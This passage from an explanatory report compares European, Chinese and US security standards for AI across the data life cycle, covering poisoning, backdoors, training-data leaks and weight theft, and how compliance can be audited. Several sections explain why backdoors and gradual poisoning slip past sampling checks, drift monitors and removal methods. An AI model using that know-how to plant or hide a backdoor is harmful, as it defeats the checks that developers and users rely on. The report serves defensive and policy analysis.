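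EN 304 223 has no rules specifically for labellers. GB/T 45674 has many, and it names data theft, leaks and poisoning among the problems it is meant to address. Its main requirements limit what one dishonest person can do:

- Labellers have to complete training and pass a test before they start work.
- Nobody may both label and review data in the same task.
- When labellers disagree, an arbitrator decides and keeps a record.
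- The labelling platform logs what users do in enough detail to trace how each item was processed.
- Every correction has a record of who made the original label, who changed it, both versions and both times.
- People who leave the job lose their access to the platform and the data.

The record of corrections helps against an employee who changes labels after reviewers have approved them, as long as the employee can't bypass the platform and edit the file directly. The test covers the law, the labelling rules, the tools, risk recognition and secure data handling. It would stop careless labellers more often than dishonest ones, who could learn the right answers and pass.

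The rules also require a reviewer to approve every example meant to make a model safer, but they require only a manual spot check of each batch of ordinary labels. Suppose the provider's 300,000 labelled messages include 400 fraudulent invoices marked "legitimate", and reviewers check 1,000 messages at random. On average, they would see 1.3 of the invoices, with about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. If they do find wrong labels, GB/T 45654 requires relabelling the batch, which could remove the rest of the poison even if nobody recognises it as an attack. Relabelling would not help against clean-label poisoning, because those labels are already correct.

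### Training

EN 304 223 requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls that give people and programs only the access they need. Training data that isn't based on public sources may exist only in those environments. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654 similarly requires companies to keep training separate from the environment where the model answers users. They can do this with different machines or with software.

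For the email provider, this means that an intruder who breaks into the chatbot service should not find customers' mail there. But the provider moves the finished model into that service, along with anything it has memorised. Separating the environments therefore protects the training data files but does not prevent reverse attacks on the model.

GB/T 45652 also requires developers to isolate each batch of training data and give it an identifier. If the provider later learns that a batch was poisoned, it can work out when the model first saw that batch and resume training from a copy saved before then, instead of starting again. The NSA guidance recommends that developers verify the training database's digital certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. This check detects tampering after the database was signed, but not poison that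 was already in it.

GB/T 45654 goes further on backdoors than the other documents. It requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors regularly and deal promptly with any they find, but it doesn't specify how to detect them. Its examples of how to remove a backdoor are fine-tuning and machine unlearning, both of which have failed in tests, so a company could follow them and still have a backdoored model.

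EN 304 223 has no provision for such an inspection. Its closest provisions concern models obtained from others. Developers and operators shall assess the risks of any external component and repeat the evaluations of a released model before using it. An operator who chooses a poorly documented model shall justify the choice in writing. Repeating a model's published evaluations is a weak test for backdoors, because those evaluations are unlikely to contain the trigger, but it could reveal a damaged or substituted file.

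The documents also differ on updates. GB/T 45654 requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates, while ETSI only recommends repeating security tests after major ones. Neither rule fits a spam filter that retrains every night on customers' reports. Each change is tiny, so the provider may never make a "major" update, even though a spammer could greatly change the filter's behavior over a year.

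Differential privacy, the only training method with a guarantee against membership inference, appears in neither EN 304 223 nor the Chinese requirements. The NSA and its partners list it among the techniques an organisation can use, but don't suggest a value for ε. They also list federated learning and recommend combining it with secure multi-party computation, which lets participants calculate a combined update without revealing their individual ones. This makes gradient inversion much harder. The new international guidance also has an annex on federated learning, according to IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*.

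### Storage and sharing

EN 304 223 requires an inventory of datasets, models and other assets, and tools to track, authenticate and secure them. It also requires developers who share model components to publish cryptographic hashes, so that recipients can check that they have the right file. The standard does not require developers to sign the hashes, so an intruder who replaces a file might replace its hash too. The NSA guidance recommends signatures that quantum computers could not forge, but for datasets rather than model components.

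If training data or weights could be confidential, ETSI requires "proportionate protections", but the standard doesn't say which attackers these should stop. The email provider might reasonably decide that its spam filter needs only ordinary access controls, while a chatbot that has memorised customers' letters needs much stronger protection. A leading AI company could also decide that protection against ordinary criminals is proportionate, and an auditor would find little basis in the text for objecting.

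The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the largest models requires clearer commitments from companies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the security measures depend on a "Security Goal", and ASIS International says companies have to specify which attackers those measures are meant to stop. A company could still choose a modest goal, but outsiders who saw it would know what the company had promised. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art, which is a higher standard than "proportionate" alone.

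ASIS International also lists what the Code requires for unreleased weights. A company has to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them;
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices it does not manage;
- protect them in transit, at rest and in temporary storage;
- admit only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspect these for unauthorised people and equipment.

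The register addresses the problem of forgotten copies, which thieves look for. It would be less useful against a partner who passes on an authorised copy, which is how the best-known leaks happened. ALLAI adds that the measures include protection against insiders.

None of the three Chinese standards has a rule specifically for keeping weights secret. GB/T 45652 requires encryption when training data moves between systems, as well as redundant backups. Backups help a company recover from tampering, but each one is another copy that a thief could take and that the company has to find when a customer asks for deletion.

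### Use in operation

EN 304 223 requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls that reduce attacks through it. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of requests, which makes it harder to reverse-engineer a model or poison it quickly. A rate limit would satisfy the wording, but it can't stop an attacker who needs only a few queries or has thousands of accounts. The standard does not require developers to check who their customers are.

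GB/T 45654 requires companies to monitor what users send to a model, to prevent malicious inputs such as "data theft" and adversarial attacks. Monitoring could catch someone who repeats an unusual prompt thousands of times, but it is less likely to catch a user who asks for the next page of a novel, or someone distilling the model with questions that resemble a student's.

The most direct provision on reverse attacks in EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers evaluate a model's outputs to make sure that users can't reverse-engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". This covers both leaks of training data and copying of the model. But a developer could argue that "non-public" excludes leaks like the names and phone numbers that researchers extracted from GPT-2, which all came from public web pages. The standard does require some security testing before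 release, but developers can choose tests unrelated to training data.

ETSI also requires operators to log what users and the system do, but only recommends analysing the logs for signs of trouble, including data poisoning. An operator can therefore comply even if nobody reads the logs until after an incident. The logs may contain private questions and documents, which makes them another set of sensitive data to protect. ETSI also recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this would help, which could include using the probes that researchers have used to recognise triggered backdoors.

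The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for interpreting changes in a monitored model's performance. A slow change is probably caused by data drift, meaning that the world has changed since training, while a sudden, large change is more likely to be an attack. The rule may work for poisoning that damages a model's overall accuracy, but a well-made backdoor causes no change that an operator would see on ordinary inputs. The rule could also lead the email provider to mistake an attack for drift if a spammer poisoned the filter a little each night.

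For recovery from a successful attack, EN 304 223 requires an incident plan and a recovery plan, and it requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery to attacks on AI. It only recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state", which is difficult after poisoning. Suppose poisoned messages entered the training set in June and the provider notices in October. If it keeps backups for three months, every one of them contains the poison. It needs an older copy and a record of when the messages arrived, but the standard only recommends recording these dates. GB/T 45654 requires backups and recovery plans for data and models but emphasizes keeping the service running, and a restored service can still have a backdoor.

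Operators can also retrain models on users' messages. EN 304 223 requires them to tell users how their data will be used, including for retraining. GB/T 45654 requires an easy way to refuse, for example one that takes no more than four clicks from the main screen. Refusing keeps a customer's messages out of future models, but the option doesn't prevent poisoning, because a spammer who wants to poison the chatbot won't opt out.

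### Disposal

TC260's 2019 diagram had no stage for deletion, and both ETSI and the Chinese drafters have since filled part of the gap. EN 304 223 covers two situations. In the first, a developer or operator who transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The wording is odd, because someone who shares ownership may have good reason to keep a copy. ETSI presumably means copies that nobody should keep, since it says disposal stops security problems passing between systems.

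A developer or operator that retires a model shall securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The title of this part includes the disposal of models, but the provision does not list the weights. A company could delete the training data and settings, leave an old weights file on a server and argue that it had complied. That file might still contain the clinic's letter, and it might be the least protected copy of the model that a thief could find.

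For individual people's records, GB/T 45652 requires companies to have a deletion policy, approve and log each deletion, and delete the information within a set time when the person asks. It only recommends making the deleted data unrecoverable, for example by overwriting or physical destruction. The NSA guidance similarly recommends erasing drives securely before reusing or retiring them. One of its methods is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it.

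Deleting data can conflict with keeping the records that help defend against poisoning. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database for tracing data, but acknowledge that developers may need to delete old material from it. The email provider could store the letters separately and keep only their hashes in the permanent record. But someone with the clinic's letter and access to the record could still hash the letter and confirm that it had been in the training set.

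None of these provisions requires a company to remove a deleted record from a model already trained on it, or to retrain a model after deleting poisoned data. If a customer asks a provider to delete a letter, the provider can satisfy GB/T 45652 by erasing the letter and every backup and logging the deletion, even if its chatbot can still reproduce the letter. Data protection law may require more, depending on whether the model counts as personal data.

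### How prEN 18282 arranges its duties

The European draft standard meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems is organised by attack instead of by stage. In the contents list from CEN-CENELEC, the clause on choosing measures has separate parts for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each of these five parts has the same headings, taken from Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A sixth part, on threats to generative AI, has none of these headings.

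Only the opening pages and contents list are public, so outsiders can see these headings but not the requirements under them. CEN-CENELEC defines two of the terms in the opening pages. "Detect" covers measures that identify an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time, for example by stopping an attack from spreading or happening again.

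The spam filter illustrates how the five might fit together, though these examples are not from the draft. The provider could prevent poisoning by checking where messages come from, and detect it by noticing that fraudulent invoices have started to get through. It could respond by switching to an older filter, and resolve the problem by deleting the bad messages and retraining. To control the damage from future attacks, it could limit how much reports from new accounts can change the filter.

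The advantage of this arrangement over a list of stages is that every attack has a separate "Resolve" heading, so the drafters had to consider how a company removes poison or deals with a leak afterwards. The other documents contain little on this. The risk is that a stage gets overlooked, and disposal does not appear in any heading in the contents list.

Before choosing measures, a company has to examine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, each of which has its own clause. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the company use another one and justify this in its technical documentation. That could matter for differential privacy, which a developer of a large model might well call unattainable. According to the introduction, the measures can't guarantee protection against every attack.

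### The provisions compared

The table compares EN 304 223, the Chinese standards, the NSA guidance and the Code of Practice. "Required" means at least one of them contains a "shall" requirement or a firm commitment relevant to the threat, even though following the document is voluntary. "Recommended" marks measures that appear only as advice, and "absent" marks notable gaps.

| Stage | Data and model poisoning | Reverse attacks | Model theft |
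|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Required: records of sources. Recommended: time of collection for web pages; hash checks on downloads | Required: legal basis for personal information; use that suits the data's sensitivity | Required: records of AI-generated training data. Absent: a clear rule on distillation without permission |
| Preparation and labelling | Required: sanitisation; separate labellers and reviewers. Recommended: a specific search for poison | Required: tools that recognise private information. Recommended: removing identifying details; deduplication | Absent |
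| Training | Required: isolated environments; regular backdoor inspection. Recommended: certificate check before each run | Recommended: differential privacy; secure multi-party computation | Required: restricted access to training environments |
| Storage and sharing | Required: hashes for shared model components. Recommended: signed datasets | Required: "proportionate" protection of confidential data and weights | Required: "proportionate" protection of confidential weights; for signatories of the Code, a register of copies and a stated security goal |
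| Use in operation | Required: logs; recovery plans. Recommended: analysing the logs; being able to restore a known good state | Required: controls on APIs; monitoring of inputs. Recommended: checking whether outputs reveal training data | Required: controls on APIs. Recommended: checking whether outputs reveal the model. Absent: identity checks on customers |
| Disposal | Required: secure disposal when data or models change hands. Absent: removing the effect of deleted poison | Required: deletion on request. Recommended: making deletion irreversible. Absent: removing deleted records from trained models | Required: secure disposal when models change hands. Absent: an explicit duty to delete a retired model's weights |

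## Can compliance be tested?

Assessors can check whether a company keeps the records and follows the procedures a standard requires, but they can't certify that a large dataset is free of poisoned data. If a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, enough for a simple backdoor, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing any of them. Assessors can learn more by attacking the system under controlled conditions. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but passing them doesn't prove that a system is secure.

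### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose an assessor wants to know how well the email provider protects its spam filter against poisoning. The assessor could confirm that a process for screening new messages exists by asking for the written procedure and for records showing that staff follow it. To find out whether the screening works, the assessor could slip 50 mislabelled invoices into the incoming data and count how many the staff catch. To find out whether the filter has been poisoned, the assessor would have to examine the filter itself and the messages that trained it.

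Customers care most about whether the filter is sound, but that is also the hardest thing to establish. Perfect records don't guarantee that a provider's filter is free of poisoning, and a careless provider may have avoided poisoning by luck.

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report, treats the certification of management systems separately from inspection, testing, verification and validation, and product certification. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a certificate, because a management system standard such as EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system, not for any particular model.

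ETSI refers assessors using EN 304 223, its baseline security standard, to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. It could specify what counts as evidence of compliance with vague provisions, such as "proportionate" protection of weights, but it can't turn the standard's recommendations into requirements. For example, EN 304 223 requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but only recommends that they use independent testers.

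### What the Chinese sampling test can find

GB/T 45654, the Chinese standard for generative AI services, has the most detailed public test among these documents. Its Appendix B, in CSET's translation, gives sample sizes and pass marks. The appendix is for reference, so a company may use other methods. The table shows some of the appendix's checks.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
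|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Personal information in training data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis in every case |
| Collection records for data the company gathered | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
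| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | 95% refused |
| Backdoors | Technical plans and training records | Both cover detection and handling |

The training data check is meant to find 29 types of unlawful and harmful content, including incitement, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Poisoning isn't on the list, although a false medical claim might count as "false and harmful information". A document that teaches a model to produce gibberish after a trigger would probably pass.

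The test is good at finding common problems. If 5% of a dataset were unlawful, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 unlawful items, and the pass mark allows only 160. The dataset would pass less than 1% of the time.

Poison is far too rare for this to work. If a fraction p of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, p is 0.00000025, and a sample of 4,000 has a 0.1% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need to sample about 12 million documents. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person nearly 17 years of full-time work, and that person would still have to recognise the poison.

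The software check uses a much larger sample. Ten per cent of a billion documents is 100 million, which would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. But the software looks for listed keywords or for the types of content in the standard, so it would probably miss them. Even if it flagged all 25, that would be far below the two million failures the pass mark allows.

The check for personal information is stricter because a single item without a legal basis means failure. But if all 4,000 sampled items pass, the assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.075% of items in the whole dataset break the rule. In a dataset of a billion documents, up to about 750,000 could still break it.

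The test of the model's answers is weaker on privacy. The bank must have at least 2,000 test questions, but only 20 have to deal with violations of privacy and another 20 with misuse of personal information. If a bank has just these minimums, a random half of it would contain about 20 of these 40 privacy questions. A chatbot could fail all 20 and still score 98%, above the pass mark of 90%.

For backdoors, the assessor reads the company's plans for finding and removing them and checks for records showing that it did so. The appendix doesn't require the assessor to run a scanner. A company that used a poor scanner, found nothing and kept good records would pass.

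Numerical checks can still help with problems that affect much of a dataset. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI has published 18 data quality metrics and that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

### Test headings in the European draft

prEN 18282, the draft standard for the AI Act's cybersecurity rule, has a clause on verification and testing. CEN-CENELEC's contents list includes "Poisoning resistance testing", "Confidentiality testing", "Composite and red-team testing" and "Acceptance criteria". A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", presumably covers when a company has to test again.

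The page numbers suggest that the clause is short. Poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria each take less than a page, while adversarial testing has four subheadings, including one on how much the attacker knows. The draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. In so little space, the drafters probably describe how a provider should set pass marks rather than give a figure for each attack.

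### Planting poison on purpose

A developer can test its defences against poisoning by attacking a copy of its own data:

1. Staff write poisoned documents with a known trigger and mix them into a copy of the raw data.
2. They run the usual filters and count how many of the documents survive.
3. They train a trial model on what remains.
4. They measure how often the trigger works, and delete the trial data and model.

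The first two steps need no training, so they cost little. If a developer plants 1,000 documents and its filters remove 890, the developer knows the filters catch about 89% of that kind of poison, give or take two percentage points.

Training the trial model takes the most computation, but that model can be smaller than the real one. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the smallest models in the 250-document experiment took about 1/470 as much computation as the largest. The attack worked at every size, so a trial on the smallest models would have correctly indicated that the largest were vulnerable.

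A small trial can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues' backdoor with a file-path trigger worked far more often in their largest model than in their smallest, so a developer who tested only the smallest would have badly underestimated the danger. The method also measures resistance only to the poison the testers thought of, so a good result with gibberish is little evidence that a model would resist false medical claims.

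### Measuring memorisation with planted records

Testers can measure how much a model memorises by planting records, often called canaries, that appear nowhere else. Suppose the email provider adds the sentence "My access code is 482913" to the training data for its chatbot, choosing the six digits at random. After training, the testers calculate the probability the model gives the sentence with each of the million possible codes, and rank the codes from most to least likely. If the model learned nothing about the planted code, that code is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking.

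Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for this in *The Secret Sharer*, which they called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks 1,000th out of a million, its exposure is about 10. Chance alone would put it that high only once in 1,000 tests. If it ranks first, its exposure is about 20, the maximum here, and an attacker could recover it by trying the most likely code. The researchers used the method to limit leaks from Smart Compose, a Google tool that completes sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

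The provider can plant some codes once, others ten times and others a hundred times to find out how often a code must be repeated before the model leaks it. This adds almost nothing to the cost of training. But the provider has to plant the codes before training begins, so an assessor who arrives later must use existing training text instead, as Google did when it tested VaultGemma.

The assessor also needs the model's probabilities, because a chatbot's ordinary answers can hide what it has memorised, as ChatGPT's did. A low exposure for planted codes doesn't show that every real record is safe. The clinic's letter may be more unusual than any of the codes, or a customer may have sent it many times.

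### Auditing a claimed ε

A developer who uses differential privacy claims a value of ε, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A mistake in the program can make the claim false even if the mathematics is right. An auditor can look for such a mistake with membership inference, because the definition limits how well any attack can do. Rearranging that limit gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

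Suppose the email provider claims an ε of 1 for its spam filter. The auditor runs the provider's training program 1,000 times with the clinic's letter in the data and 1,000 times without it. The attack classifies the letter as a member of the training data in 200 of the first set of runs and 10 of the second, so its true-positive rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 1%. With a tiny δ, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3. Allowing for chance reduces this lower bound to a little over 2, which still disproves the claim.

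Audits of this kind have caught real errors. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested an open-source program for private training and showed with near certainty that it did not provide the protection its developers claimed.

An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it. If the attack does no better than guessing, the formula gives a lower limit of zero, and the auditor can't tell whether the training is private or the attack is poor. Claims of a high ε are also very hard to disprove. To disprove a claim of ε = 8, even an attack that found every member would have to wrongly flag fewer than one non-member in 2,981. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 training runs without the letter, with no false alarms in any of them.

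Thousands of training runs are practical for a spam filter but not for a large language model. An auditor can instead prepare many test records, decide by coin toss whether to include each one in a single training run, and then try to guess which ones the model was trained on. This takes far less computing, but it usually gives a weaker lower limit and needs a different calculation, because the records share one model.

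### Paying people to steal the weights

A company can test how well it protects a model's weights by hiring people to try to steal them. It can store a dummy file under the same protection and have the testers go after that instead of the real weights, to see whether they can copy it out of the building and how long its staff take to notice. The dummy should be as small as the most compressed copy of the model that would still be useful, because a larger file would make limits on outgoing traffic look more effective than they are.

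A realistic test costs about as much as the attack it imitates. Going by the attack budgets in RAND's security levels, a leading AI company could pay for a test at SL3 ($1 million), and perhaps at SL4 ($10 million). No company is likely to spend $1 billion on one test at SL5. Hired testers also can't legally blackmail an employee or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, so an assessor has to use designs and inspections to judge some of the protection against governments.

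One failed attempt to steal a model is weak evidence of security. Even if three equally skilled teams tried independently and failed, a fourth could still have up to a 63% chance of success, at the usual 95% confidence. A successful attempt is much more informative because it reveals a route the company can close. For the same reason, companies are unlikely to publish the details, and customers may have to rely on an auditor's summary.

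### Systems that change after the audit

The email provider's spam filter retrains every night, so a test in January may be a poor guide to how the filter behaves in June. When ETSI launched TS 104 008, a specification for continuous assessment, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains how the method works. A company gathers the laws, standards and contracts that apply to its system and turns them into measurements with thresholds. Software then collects evidence, such as logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data, and compares it with the thresholds. A new cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event, such as a model update or an unexpected drop in performance. If the company fixes a problem, the next cycle tests whether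 the fix worked. The company can assess the results itself or give outside auditors access to them.

To help detect a spammer who poisons the filter a little each night, the provider could run the same 1,000 fraudulent invoices through it every morning and raise an alarm if it catches fewer than 95% of them. If the provider compared each night's filter only with the previous one, it might never notice the gradual decline.

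Continuous measurement doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. For example, a backdoor with an unknown trigger wouldn't change the results of the invoice test each morning. The company also derives the thresholds itself, so an outside auditor needs to examine those as well as the results.

### Fixed controls or required results?

Standards experts disagree about whether a standard should prescribe particular controls or require a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. Appendix B of GB/T 45654 is close to the first approach. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. Two assessors who count the keywords should get the same answer, and a small company knows what it has to do. But the count doesn't show whether the list catches anything, and the committee would have to revise the standard if attackers made keyword filters useless.

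Precise rules aren't necessarily easy to enforce either, as CSET's doubts about the stricter Chinese measures suggest.

EN 304 223 is closer to the other end. Its requirement that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks will still apply to attacks invented next year. But it leaves much of the decision to operators. They must apply controls to the risks they identify, and ETSI lets them consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". An operator willing to accept a lot of risk could therefore justify weak controls.

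prEN 18282 raises a similar problem by accepting alternative measures that a provider can justify. There are good reasons for this. A method that works for a spam filter may be impossible for a large language model, and a rigid rule could force a company to use an outdated defence. Many developers also depend on open or purchased data with incomplete records, so a rule that demanded full control over every source would exclude them.

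The value of such a justification depends on who reads it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the AI Act lets providers assess their own conformity, so outsiders may not see it until something goes wrong.

The AI Act relies partly on conformity assessment procedures from older EU product laws. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately consider risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems. If they are right, a product could get a light check because its mechanical dangers are small, even though an attacker could easily poison its model.

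Another concern is who writes the rules. Jacobs and colleagues cite a case that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened in 2025 on how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in adopting harmonised standards for AI. Who writes a standard matters more when it leaves terms such as "appropriate" undefined, because its drafters can influence what companies later accept as normal practice.

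ETSI is adding detail to the general rules in EN 304 223. Its planned technical report, TR 104 159, will apply them to generative AI and cover confidentiality risks, among other subjects. ETSI promises "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary.

A standard could also prescribe the test and let developers choose the control. For example, it might require developers to report what share of a set of planted documents their filters removed. Assessors could then compare companies, and a developer could switch to a better filter without waiting for a new edition of the standard. But developers would soon tune their filters to any published set of documents, so assessors would have to keep writing new ones and withhold them until the test.
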